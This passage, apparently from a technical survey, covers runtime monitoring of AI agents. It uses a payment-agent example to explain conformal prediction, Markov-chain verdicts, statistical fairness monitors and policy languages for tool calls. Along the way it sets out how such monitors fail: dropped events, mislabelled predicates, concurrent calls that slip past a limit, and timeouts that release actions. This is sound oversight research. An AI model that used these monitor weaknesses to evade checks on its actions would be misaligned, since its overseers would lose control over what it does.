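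For rare events, the verdict can depend on how transitions missing from the recordings are treated. ProbGuard's household version adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that none gets probability zero just because it was not recorded. If the payment company did the same after 10,000 attempts with 499 retries and no wrongful release, the estimated chance of a wrongful release per payment would be 1/9,503, or 1.05 in 10,000. Clause 6 would fail because of the added count. Without the added counts, the estimate would be zero and the clause would hold, but the data would not support that verdict any better.

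*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, cites the 65% reduction as the result of a single study on household agents. The review describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules on such agents, but notes that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

### Conformal prediction for STL

A predictive monitor can use a neural network instead of a Markov chain. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to predict the rest of a signal, then use past prediction errors to calculate how reliable the prediction is.

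Suppose the company predicts at 10:00 every day the smallest exposure margin of that day, which is the robustness value of its exposure limit. For each of 99 earlier days that it did not use to train the predictor, it subtracts the actual margin from the predicted one, so a large error means that the prediction was too optimistic. It sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest, say €4,000. If today comes from the same distribution as those days, today's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is at most €4,000 with a probability of at least 95%. The monitor therefore reports that the exposure will stay below its limit if the predicted margin is €6,000, but gives no verdict if it is €3,000.

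In general, for K earlier runs and a failure probability δ, the error bound C is the p-th smallest error, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. If p is greater than K, there is no finite bound. A failure probability of 5% requires at least 19 earlier days, and 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 days, or more than 27 years.

The 95% applies to all days, including those on which the monitor draws no conclusion. Suppose the predicted margin exceeds €4,000 on only one day in ten. Exposure could then exceed the limit on half of those days, and the prediction would still be too optimistic by more than €4,000 on only 5% of all days. Lindemann and colleagues note that their guarantee is an average over new runs and over the choice of earlier runs. An assurance case should therefore not present it as a 95% chance that a particular favourable verdict is correct.

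This direct method doesn't show why a forecast is bad. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which puts an error bound around the predicted signal at each future moment and then calculates the worst robustness value within these bounds. This lets an engineer see which part of the formula is at risk. But to keep the overall failure probability at δ over H future moments, the method must limit each bound's failure probability to δ/H. For 200 moments and δ = 5%, this requires at least 3,999 earlier runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

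They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above a minimum altitude for the next two seconds, using 5,680 runs for calibration. The direct method's error bound held in 96 of 100 new runs, close to the intended 95%, and neither method wrongly predicted that the aircraft would stay high enough. In tests on two controllers of a simulated self-driving car, with only 200 calibration runs, the direct method's bound for a lane-keeping rule held in 95 of 100 runs for each controller. One of its predictions that the car would follow this rule was wrong.

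Conformal prediction assumes that the earlier runs and the new one have the same distribution. Papers often call the method distribution-free because that distribution can have any shape. (Strictly, the runs only need to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information.) A new model behind the payment agent breaks the assumption that the runs are alike in this way, and so may a fraudster who changes tactics.

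The monitor can also change how the system behaves. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case robustness value triggers a safety override. After an override, the system no longer behaves as it did in runs without one, so errors measured in those runs may be of little use for predicting what happens next.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, tested the effect of a change in distribution by adding slightly more noise to an aircraft's altitude than in the calibration runs. The ordinary direct method then missed its target of 80%, but a corrected version met it. The correction assumes a known limit ε on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. In the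 test ε was 0.142, so the corrected method used roughly the 94th percentile of past errors instead of the 80th.

If the shift ε is as large as the failure probability δ, even the largest past error is too small to serve as a bound, and no finite bound exists. A company that wants a failure probability of 5% can tolerate only a shift smaller than 0.05. It also has to justify its value of ε, and estimating that value requires data from the changed system. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions, which also requires some data from deployment.

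### Verdicts on LTL formulas in an unknown Markov chain

A Markov chain can also help with LTL formulas that get no verdict from an ordinary monitor, such as G(alert → F answered). With probability 1, an execution of a finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits each state in the group infinitely often. Once a monitor identifies this group, it can determine what will happen infinitely often.

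*Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) shows that a monitor can find an execution that satisfies a given LTL formula if such executions have a positive probability and the monitor can observe the system's states. It needs to observe them to detect when the system returns to a state. The monitor restarts the system whenever the current execution looks unlikely to satisfy the formula. With probability 1, it restarts the system only finitely often, and the last execution satisfies the formula.

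Fischer's monitor evaluates the current execution instead of restarting it. It records the states and transitions seen so far, combined with the state of an automaton for the formula, and finds the group of states that the execution now seems to be cycling through. The verdict is true if staying in that group forever would satisfy the formula, and false otherwise. If the current state is new, the monitor usually gives no verdict yet.

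Suppose the payment service moves from "idle" to "alert open", then to "answered" and back to "idle". After one full round the verdict on G(alert → F answered) is true, because every round includes an answer. The verdict would be wrong if the service could leave this loop by a transition that the monitor has not seen yet. Fischer therefore assumes a known lower bound p on the probability of every transition that can occur. If the service has left each state in the loop at least m times, the confidence score is

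(1/(1 − p))ᵐ.

A score of 100 means that the trace is at least 100 times as probable under the best-fitting chain as under any chain in which the verdict could be wrong. It does not mean that the verdict is 99% likely to be correct. Calculating that likelihood would require a prior probability for each possible chain, which makes little sense for a system that somebody designed.

For a score of 100, the service has to leave each state 459 times if p = 0.01 and about 46,000 times if p = 0.0001. If p could be arbitrarily small, the score would never rise above 1, because a sufficiently rare exit would explain any trace almost as well as no exit. The company therefore has to justify p with something other than the trace.

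The assumption of finitely many recognizable states is harder to meet for an AI agent. If a state includes the agent's whole conversation, it never occurs twice. If the states are as coarse as "alert open", the monitor can miss a failure. Suppose the service has answered 500 alerts and then crashes during the next one. From then on the monitor sees only "alert open", but the recorded transitions still include a path from "alert open" to "answered", so the verdict remains true and the score stops rising but does not fall.

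Fischer illustrates the method with artificial chains in which about 58% of executions satisfy the formula. Two procedures estimated this share using the same total number of steps. One stopped each of 100 executions at the same length, and the other followed each execution until its score reached 100. The second procedure approached the correct share much faster when the loop that satisfies the formula was small. It was less efficient when the loop was large, because it needed many steps to leave every state often enough and could therefore examine fewer executions.

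## Statistical expressions estimated from the observed run

Clause 7 is the claim that approval rates do not differ between groups of customers. A monitor can estimate the two rates from the log, without the model that PCTL requires, and report a confidence interval for their difference.

### Two languages for rates and averages

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, describe two languages for such claims. The smaller one, probabilistic specification expressions (PSEs), treats the service as a Markov chain whose states the monitor can see but whose probabilities nobody knows. The term ρ(r|q) stands for the probability that the chain moves from state q to state r. The rest of the grammar is arithmetic, with κ for any number:

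φ ::= κ | ρ(r|q) | φ + φ | φ − φ | φ · φ | 1 ÷ φ

For the service's refund requests, let A and B mean that a request arrives from a customer in group A or group B, and let Y and N mean approval and refusal. The quantity in clause 7 is then

ρ(Y|A) − ρ(Y|B).

Papers on fairness call this difference demographic parity. It is zero when the approval rates are equal. Disparate impact is the corresponding ratio, ρ(Y|A) ÷ ρ(Y|B), which should be close to 1. When approvals are rare, a small difference can correspond to a large ratio. Rates of 90% and 85% have a ratio of 1.06, while rates of 10% and 5% have a ratio of 2, although each pair differs by five points.

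An expression's value is a number, so the company also has to choose a tolerance. No amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero, because the interval always has some width. With a tolerance of five points, the verdict is true if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 points, false if it all lies outside that range, and inconclusive otherwise.

The larger language, bounded specification expressions (BSEs), comes from Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*. It replaces transition probabilities with long-run averages. An atomic function ν gives every sequence of n consecutive observations a value between fixed limits a and b, and the grammar is

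φ ::= κ | ν | φ + φ | φ · φ | 1 ÷ φ.

After t observations w₁, …, wₜ, the value of ν is its average over all sequences of length n in the log:

(1/(t − n + 1)) · Σ ν(wᵢ, …, wᵢ₊ₙ₋₁), for i from 1 to t − n + 1.

Its value on the whole run is the limit of this average as t grows. For example, let ρ(AY) be the average of the function that is 1 on the pair "A, Y" and 0 on every other pair. The log "A, Y, B, N, A, N" contains five adjacent pairs, one of which is "A, Y", so the average is 1/5. The approval rate for group A is ρ(AY) ÷ (ρ(AY) + ρ(AN)), or 1/2.

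BSEs can also describe amounts. If ν is the refund amount for customers in group A and 0 for everyone else, dividing the average of ν by group A's share of the observations gives that group's average refund. The company must know an upper limit for refunds, because the width of the interval depends on b − a. The 2023 version of the language also has comparisons and logical operators, so it can express the five-point tolerance itself.

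### From single decisions to an interval

The PSE monitor records a 1 for each approved request from group A and a 0 for each refused one, and does the same for group B. If the service is a Markov chain with these states, the decisions on each group are independent trials with a fixed probability. To estimate the difference, the monitor pairs the first decision on group A with the first on group B, the second with the second, and so on:

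| Pair | Group A | Group B | Difference | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true value. For m independent values from a range of width σ, the error is at most

ε = √(σ² · ln(2/δ) / (2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The monitor outputs the average plus or minus ε. In clause 7 each difference lies between −1 and 1, so σ is 2. After 10,000 pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.7 points on either side of the average.

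If group A makes more requests than group B, unpaired decisions pile up. The monitor stores only their counts, in integer variables called registers. To form a new pair, it draws a decision at random in proportion to the counts. This is valid because the order of independent trials carries no information. But two copies of the monitor can report slightly different intervals for the same log, so an auditor needs the random seed to reproduce a verdict.

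The product ρ(Y|A) · ρ(N|A) is the probability that the service approves one request from group A and refuses another. The monitor takes the two factors from different requests. Multiplying the two outcomes for a single request would always give 0, because no request can be both approved and refused. For division, the monitor estimates the numerator and denominator separately and combines their intervals. An expression of size n with at most one division needs on the order of n² registers, but with several divisions the number can grow exponentially.

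Henzinger and colleagues tested the PSE monitor on two simulated examples. In the first, a bank grants or refuses loans to applicants from two groups and observes whether borrowers repay. One version of the test measured demographic parity, and another measured equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay. In the second example, a college sets a minimum grade, and applicants can pay for private lessons to reach it. The monitor estimated the social burden, which is the average amount a qualified applicant spends.

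| Test | Size of the expression | Registers | Average time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, demographic parity | 1 | 15 | 13.0 microseconds |
| Lending, equal opportunity | 5 | 29 | 21.6 microseconds |
| Admission, social burden | 19 | 46 | 53.8 microseconds |

A 2017 laptop was fast enough for all three. The 95% intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centred on the true values. This shows that the estimates are right on average, but ten runs are too few to confirm that 95% of intervals contain the true value. The data came from Markov chains, so the tests also could not show how well the monitor works on other kinds of system.

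Equal opportunity is harder to monitor outside a simulation, because a real bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that the classical setting assumes the bank learns this about every applicant.

### One interval for the whole expression, or one for each part

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky published an earlier monitoring language for fairness in 2019. According to Henzinger and colleagues, it is more expressive than PSEs in two ways. It has logical connectives, so one formula can require that approval rates differ by at most five percentage points and that average refunds differ by at most €10. It can also express individual fairness, which clause 5 requires.

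Its monitor estimates each probability separately and then combines the intervals, which usually gives a wider result than estimating the whole expression at once. As in the indirect method of conformal prediction, the monitor has to divide the permitted error among the intervals. With two intervals and a total of 5%, each may be wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so it has to be wider. For a sum of ten probabilities with equally many trials, the Hoeffding formula gives a combined interval about 27% wider than a single estimate of the sum. Separate intervals also ignore connections between the terms. For example, the probabilities of approval and refusal can't add up to more than 1, but the upper ends of their intervals can.

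Henzinger and colleagues state that their estimates are always at least as accurate. However, they compared the methods on sums of transitions out of a single state, where every term has the same number of trials. Clause 7 compares two groups that may differ in size:

| Requests from A | Requests from B | Error when paired | Error when estimated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |
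| 90,000 | 10,000 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |

With 90,000 requests from group A, pairing leaves 80,000 of them unused. For a small minority group, the older method is better.

The connectives themselves don't cause the wider intervals. Henzinger and colleagues point out that they could add connectives to PSEs in the same way. The permitted error has to be divided only when a formula combines several different estimates, so comparing one estimate with two limits, such as −5 and 5 points, doesn't require it.

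### How many trials are enough

Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the number of trials shows how much data a claim needs. To estimate a single approval rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, the company needs

ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 18,445

independent decisions. The difference between two groups has twice the range, so it needs four times as many pairs, or 73,778. If the service decides 1,000 refunds a day and one in ten comes from group B, collecting these pairs takes about two years.

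Clause 6 limits wrongful releases to 1 in 10,000 payments. The company only has to show that the rate is below this limit, and a long run without any wrongful release is strong evidence of that. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, the probability of n payments without a wrongful release would be at most 0.9999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 29,956, which is three days of payments. This calculation requires far fewer payments than Hoeffding's inequality, which would take about 184 million to estimate the rate to within 0.0001.

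A service with half the permitted rate of wrongful releases would pass this test, by completing 29,956 payments without one, only about 22% of the time. If one wrongful release occurs, the company needs about 47,400 payments in total to support the same claim, and it should set the rule for extending the test before the test starts. Both calculations assume independent trials. If a fraudster sends the same request a hundred times and the agent makes the same mistake each time, the hundred wrongful releases in the log provide little more information than one would.

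### Correct at each moment or at every moment

A monitor updates its interval after every decision, so a confidence level of 95% can mean two things. Let v be the true value and Iₜ the interval after t observations.

- A monitor is **pointwise sound** if, for every t, the probability that v lies in Iₜ is at least 95%.
- It is **uniformly sound** if the probability that v lies in Iₜ for every t is at least 95%.

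The difference matters to a company that suspends its agent at the first alarm. Suppose the two approval rates are equal and the company starts a new estimate each month. If each month's interval has a 5% chance of excluding zero, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The company acts on whichever interval raises an alarm, and the pointwise guarantee does not cover an interval selected this way. With a uniformly sound monitor, the chance of ever suspending a fair agent is at most 5%, however long the company watches.

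Keeping all the data in one growing estimate makes the errors less independent but does not solve the problem. Henzinger and colleagues consider a fair coin whose outcomes count as 1 and −1. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average after t tosses keeps straying from zero by about √(2 ln ln t / t). The pointwise error bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/√t, so with probability 1 the interval eventually excludes the true value. At 95% confidence, this argument applies only after more than 10¹⁷ observations, so the certainty of an error does not matter in practice. But the probability that at least one interval has been wrong grows long before then.

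A simple way to get a uniform guarantee is to allow an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²) at each moment t, which adds up to δ over all moments. A method by Howard and colleagues, which Henzinger and colleagues use for PSEs, divides time into stretches of increasing length and needs only one error probability per stretch. The table compares the error bounds for a single approval rate at 95% confidence, using the formulas in the two 2025 papers.

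| Decisions | Pointwise | Uniform, permitted error for each moment | Uniform, permitted error for each stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 25.9 points | 28.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.36 points | 3.36 points | 3.08 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.136 points | 0.399 points | 0.322 points |

The newer method is an exponential improvement in the sense that it replaces ln t in the formula with ln ln t. However, its interval is only 8% narrower than the older method's at 10,000 decisions, and it is wider at 100. With either method, the uniform guarantee makes intervals two to three times as wide as pointwise ones, which are sufficient for a report on a date fixed in advance.

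Waiting for a good result causes the same problem as stopping at a bad one. If the company searches its log for any stretch of 29,956 payments without a wrongful release, it will eventually find such a stretch, even if the service exceeds the limit. The company therefore has to choose the stretch before it sees the results.

### Fair in expectation, biased in every run

An expression's value can refer to the average over all possible runs or to the run that actually happens. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1. The measure of fairness is the probability of heads minus the probability of tails, which is 0.8 for coin A and −0.8 for coin B.

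In the first experiment, someone picks a coin at random before every toss. In the second, they pick a coin once and toss it forever. Both experiments have the same expected value, 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · (−0.8) = 0, but in the second, every run is heavily biased one way or the other.

The same could happen at the payment company if it tossed a coin in January to choose between two models for its agent, one favouring group A and the other group B, each by eight points. The procedure would be fair in expectation, but every customer that year would deal with a biased agent. An assurance claim about the deployed agent should therefore refer to the actual run.

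The BSE definition given above does this, because it takes the limit of averages along one run. If p is the long-run share of heads, the measure is p − (1 − p). It is 0.8 or −0.8 in the second experiment and 0 in the first, where p is 0.5. (The 2025 paper prints 0.5 as the value for the first experiment, but that is the share of heads. Its own formula gives 0.)

In some runs, the average has no limit. If a sequence alternates between blocks of zeros and ones, each twice as long as the previous block, its average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the limit exists for every Markov chain with finitely many states.

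### When the monitor cannot see the whole state

Decisions after "group A" may not be independent if they depend on something that changes slowly and that the monitor cannot observe. Cano and colleagues illustrate this with the two coins again, but now the person tossing them only occasionally switches coins. If a switch happens once in 100,000 tosses on average, there is a 90% chance that the first 10,000 tosses all use one coin. In that case, a monitor that assumes independent tosses reports a share of heads near 0.9 or 0.1, with a stated error of at most 1.4 points, although the long-run share is 0.5.

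The BSE monitor allows for this by using the mixing time τ, which is roughly the number of steps the chain takes to forget where it started. The monitor stores the last n observations and a running average for each atomic function. Its pointwise error bound is

ε = √(ln(2/δ) · 9τn²(b − a)²t / (2(t − n + 1)²)).

For a long log, this bound is about 3n√τ times the Hoeffding bound. The monitor then combines the intervals of the atomic functions according to the expression. Division can make the error much larger. For example, dividing a value between 0.40 and 0.44 by one between 0.48 and 0.52 gives a result between 0.77 and 0.92, so an error of 0.02 in each value becomes an error of about 0.07 in the result.

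Henzinger and colleagues tested this monitor on a lending model with 171 states, where it observed an applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. Their upper bound on the mixing time was about 170,590 steps. With that bound and n = 2, the intervals are almost 2,500 times as wide as for independent trials. After about 700 million steps, the estimate of demographic parity had nearly settled, but its interval still ran from −1 to 1, the full range of possible values. They calculated that reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 10¹² observations. For ρ(AY) − ρ(BY), which needs no division, the same error would take about 4 billion observations, or about 550 years at 10,000 requests a day with two observations per request.

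Updates took 47 microseconds on average for demographic parity and 18 for the version without division, but the slowest took 0.2 and 3.2 seconds respectively. The paper's summary that updates take less than a millisecond is true only of the averages. A company that holds back a decision until the monitor finishes would have to plan for the slowest case.

A tighter bound on the mixing time makes the intervals much narrower. In a second test, a random walk on the corners of a cube, a general method gave a bound of 204.94 steps and a method suited to the walk gave 7.45. The error is proportional to √τ, so the general bound makes the intervals about five times as wide and requires 27 times as many observations for the same precision.

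The assurance case has to justify its bound on the mixing time with more than the log, because a service that has never switched behaviour looks the same there as one that is about to switch. The method also assumes that the chain starts in its stationary distribution, so the probability of each state stays the same over time. Henzinger and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for a system that has been running for a long time. The assumption needs a new justification after the company replaces the agent's model.

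The PSE monitor needs neither assumption, so the company should check whether it needs the BSE monitor. If every request comes independently from the same population and the agent keeps no memory between requests, decisions on group A are independent trials even when the credit score is hidden, so a hidden score alone is not a reason to use the BSE monitor. The decisions are no longer independent trials if the agent learns from earlier cases or a reviewer's strictness varies from week to week.

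### When the probabilities change

All these monitors rely on the probabilities staying fixed. If the approval rate for group A instead rises by a thousandth of a percentage point with every request, then after 10,000 requests it has risen by ten points, and the average over the whole log is five points below the present rate. The Hoeffding interval extends only 1.4 points from the average, so it would probably not contain the present rate.

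Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, remove the assumption of fixed probabilities for one kind of change. Their example is the difference in average credit score between two groups of bank customers. When a borrower repays a loan, the borrower's score rises by 1, so the average of a group of N people rises by 1/N. A default lowers it by the same amount. The monitor knows this rule but not the initial average. It subtracts all earlier changes from each observed score, averages the results to estimate the initial value, and adds the changes back:

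| Applicant | Score | Loan | Change in the group's average | Score minus earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | repaid | +0.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | repaid | +0.1 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 6 | not yet decided | – | 5.8 |

In this group of ten people, the estimated initial average is 5.9. Two repayments have since added a total of 0.2, so the current estimate is 6.1. The error bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so drift alone doesn't widen the interval if the rule is correct. The guarantee is pointwise, so it does not cover a company that stops at the first alarm.

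In simulations with two lending policies, the monitor's output matched the true difference throughout, and an update took 3 microseconds on average. One policy maximized the bank's profit, while the other also gave eligible people in both groups the same chance of a loan. In the long run, the profit-maximizing policy distributed credit scores more fairly. An equal-chance policy can grant more loans to people who are likely to default, and each default lowers their group's average score. A monitor that checked only approval rates would not have detected this effect on credit scores.

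The method suits credit scores because a fixed rule determines how they change. The payment company has no such rule for its agent's approval rate, since nobody can calculate how much a new model or a new type of fraud will change that rate. If a rule is even slightly wrong, the error grows with every observation while the reported interval shrinks.

Cano and colleagues survey what a monitor can estimate under different assumptions. They use coins as a simple model, and the table restates their results in terms of approval rates.

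| Assumption | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| none | the share of approvals so far, exactly |
| one fixed probability | the present and the long-run approval rate |
| a Markov chain whose states the monitor can see | the present rate and rates a fixed number of steps ahead |
| a Markov chain with hidden states, a stationary start and a known bound on the mixing time | long-run rates only |
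| a probability that changes by a known rule | the present rate |

The first row needs no statistics, because the monitor only has to count. But without assumptions, the count gives no information about the long run. If a service has refused every request so far, the log is the same whether the service will keep refusing forever or approve everything from tomorrow.

The company can therefore make clause 7 easier to support by claiming only that "last quarter's approval rates differed by at most five points." A stream language can check this exactly from the recorded decisions, even if the agent learned, the customers changed or the company replaced the model mid-quarter. Like the percentage in clause 4, however, these rates do not measure the underlying probabilities, and with a small group they can differ by more than five points by chance alone.

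## Events, predicates and policies for tool-using AI agents

The formulas so far have used predicates such as *approved* and *released* as if their truth values were given. For an AI agent, someone has to derive these values from tool calls, which are the agent's requests to run functions such as "release payment" or "send e-mail". If the values are wrong, the monitor can give a wrong verdict, even if it has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

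### Histories that look the same to the monitor

Ferrando's condition for a sufficient observation function requires the same answer for any two histories that look the same to the monitor. Discarding events that seem irrelevant can break this condition. For example, a policy might require an approval at most six events before a release. If the logging code leaves out look-ups to save space, the monitor may be unable to tell whether the approval was recent enough.

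| History | Events | Distance from approval to release | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve, look-up, check, look-up, check, look-up, check, release | 7 | violation |
| B | approve, check, check, check, release | 4 | allowed |

Without the look-ups, history A becomes identical to history B. Its approval looks more recent than it was, and no monitor can give the right answer for both histories. A monitor could reject the release in both cases, which is safe but blocks a legitimate payment. The problem doesn't arise if the limit is in hours and the remaining events keep their timestamps, or if the rule accepts an approval of any age.

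Ferrando also tested the effect of removing two other kinds of information, using an agent that sends incident reports. Each report needed an approval for its own incident. The approvals came from LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and the reports went out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. When the monitors received all the relevant events, they decided correctly on six unsafe and two safe requests. Without incident numbers, they let one unsafe report through because they accepted an approval for a different incident. When the temporal monitor received only the MCP events, it had no record of the approvals, so it blocked both safe reports.

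### Attempts and completed actions

If a monitor blocks a release, the log contains an attempt but no payment has gone out. Ferrando's tests count an approval when it is complete, but a risky action as soon as the agent attempts it, because the monitor must decide before the software runs the call. For the payment service, *approved* should therefore become true when the approval system confirms the approval, and *released* when the agent calls the release function.

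This choice affects what happens after a blocked attempt. Under LTL₃, one unapproved attempt makes the verdict on clause 1 permanently false. If the service blocks every release while the verdict is false, it will never make another payment, even an approved one. A company may want to stop the agent after its first unapproved attempt, but the verdict is not evidence that later payments are unsafe.

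The alternative is to evaluate only the inner formula, released → P approved, at each attempt. This blocks the unapproved release but still allows a later, approved one. A second monitor can keep the permanent record of violations. Resetting the monitor after each blocked attempt works less well, because it can also erase valid approvals or the record that someone withdrew one.

Ferrando proves that blocking keeps the completed actions within a safety property under four conditions:

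1. Every action with an effect passes through a point where the software can hold it.
2. The system checks and carries out actions one at a time, so the monitor judges each one against what has actually happened.
3. The software waits for the monitor's verdict, and the monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

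The proof is by induction. The empty history satisfies the rule, a blocked action leaves the history unchanged, and an action that goes ahead has passed the check.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the exposure is €10,000 and the agent tries to release two payments of €25,000 at the same moment. Each check calculates a new exposure of €35,000, which is below the €50,000 limit, so both payments go out and the exposure reaches €60,000. The fourth condition fails if the software releases a payment whenever the monitor takes too long to respond.

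Holding each call adds little time by itself. In Ferrando's benchmarks, a guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor and 1.17 milliseconds with eight monitors that answered immediately. Real monitors also take time to compute their answers.

### Predicates that a neural network computes

Some facts are not in any database. Whether an invoice looks forged, or whether a camera image contains a stop sign, may be the output of a neural network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe such systems in a first-order past-time logic similar to DejaVu's, with arithmetic added. Their formulas ignore the inside of the network and refer only to its outputs, such as the type of an object, its position and the network's confidence. In slightly simplified notation, one rule for a car is

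G ∀t₁. (time(t₁) ∧ ¬stopped) → ¬∃t₂ ∃c. (¬stopped S (stop_sign(c) ∧ c ≥ 0.9 ∧ time(t₂) ∧ t₁ − t₂ > 0.3)).

The car violates this rule if it keeps moving for more than 0.3 seconds after the network reports a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.9. The paper's English version instead forbids the car to be moving if it has identified a sign within the last 0.3 seconds. That leaves no time to react, and it accepts a car that has ignored a sign for one second.

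The formula covers only the signs that the network reports. If the network misses a sign, the car drives on and the verdict remains true. Bensalem and colleagues also write rules that compare the network's output with the real world. For example, the network must report a pedestrian at almost the same position as each real pedestrian within a given distance of the car. A monitor in the car can't check this rule because it has no access to the pedestrians' true positions, but engineers can test the network against the rule beforehand on labelled images. An assurance case therefore needs these test results as well as the monitor's verdicts.

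The effect of a classifier's errors on the verdict depends on the predicate's role in the formula. Suppose the payment company requires a second approval for every invoice that a classifier marks as suspicious. Of 10,000 invoices, 100 are forged. The classifier marks 90 of these and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Even if the service follows the rule perfectly and the verdict is always true, ten forged invoices get no second approval, and 85% of second approvals go to genuine invoices. A higher confidence threshold would reduce this extra work, but the classifier would miss more forgeries.

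In that rule, the classifier decides when an obligation arises. A false positive is more dangerous if the classifier decides whether the service has met it. Suppose a network reads staff e-mails to decide whether someone has approved a payment, and wrongly reports an approval at one event in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval within 1,000 events is 63%. After the first false approval, P approved stays true, so clause 1 accepts every later release. Clause 3 is less vulnerable, because a false approval covers only one payment and expires after 24 hours.

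A second monitor with its own source of information can catch some of these errors. Ferrando tested two monitors on six unsafe and 28 safe requests by an agent that repairs systems and reports on incidents. The first, a temporal monitor, relied on a yes-or-no label for whether a report contained a secret. It missed a mislabeled report that contained a secret and a report to an unapproved destination. The second read the report's text and destination but had no data on approvals, so it missed two repairs whose approvals were missing or too old. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the safe ones. The second monitor only searched for one fixed piece of text, so the test doesn't show how well software can detect secrets in general.

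### What agent policy languages can refer to

Many rules for AI agents concern only the current tool call, for example "refuse any transfer above €10,000". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* places two well-known rule languages, AgentSpec and Progent, in this group. An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. Clause 1 in this form, written in words, is

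when the agent calls *release*, if there is no approval on record, block the call.

The rule works only if other code keeps the record. It can express clause 1 if that code sets a flag to true at the first approval, and clause 3 if the rule's condition can query a table of payments, requesters and approvers. But an auditor who reads the rule can't see what counts as an approval or how long an approval lasts, because the other code defines both. The boundary isn't sharp, and according to the same study, some AgentSpec rules do refer to earlier events.

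Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, has operators for the order of tool calls. If approvals appear in the log as calls, clause 3 becomes

```
before(
  release(payment = p), True,
  approve(payment = q, by = m),
  p == q && state(requester(p)) != m
)
```

A payment p may be released only after it has been approved by a person m who is not its requester. The operator relates only two calls, so the requester's name comes from the payment system through *requester*, a read-only function that the system's developers must supply. Replacing the last condition with True gives clause 1. Agent-C has no clock windows, so the 24-hour limit would need another such function.

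Before a tool call runs, Agent-C combines the policy, the trace and the proposed call into one first-order formula and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the policy. If the solver finds no such continuation, Agent-C discards the call and the language model generates another. MonPoly doesn't look ahead in this way, because no algorithm can decide whether such a continuation exists for every first-order temporal formula. Agent-C limits its solver to two minutes and also discards the call if the solver reaches no answer. The agent may then fail to finish its task, but it does not break the policy.

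ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present, uses contracts with two parts. An assumption describes what the agent's environment must provide, such as valid approval records, and a guarantee describes what the agent must then do. Both are LTL formulas over finite traces. The guarantee for clause 1 is

(¬Call(release) U Call(approve)) ∨ G ¬Call(release).

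Separating a contract's assumption from its guarantee helps show whether the agent or its environment caused a problem. The contract's value is "fail" if the agent has permanently broken its guarantee, but "idle" if the assumption has permanently failed. Otherwise it is "active".

ContrAgent can't quantify over payments, but it can compare a field of a call with a stored value. Clause 3 could become

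G(Call(release) → Match(payment, approved_payment)) ∧ G(Call(approve) → ¬Match(approver, requester)).

Each stored name has one value, so this version suits sessions that handle one payment at a time. It is also stricter than clause 3, because it forbids people from approving their own requests even if the service never releases the money.

With finite traces, a monitor can reach a verdict on claims such as G(alert → F answered), which an LTL₃ monitor never can. The contract fails if an alert is still unanswered when the agent's session ends. Until then an answer may still come, so ContrAgent can't use an unanswered alert as a reason to block anything.

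| Language | What a rule can refer to | Clause 1 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on the current call | the proposed call and facts that other code has stored | with a stored flag | with a table of approvals |
| Past-time LTL | the order of yes-or-no events | yes | no |
| Agent-C | pairs of calls, their data and the state of the tools | yes | yes, but the time limit needs an extra function |
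| ContrAgent | yes-or-no tests, stored values, counters and assumptions | yes | one payment at a time |
| MFOTL | any number of events, their data and clock time | yes | yes |

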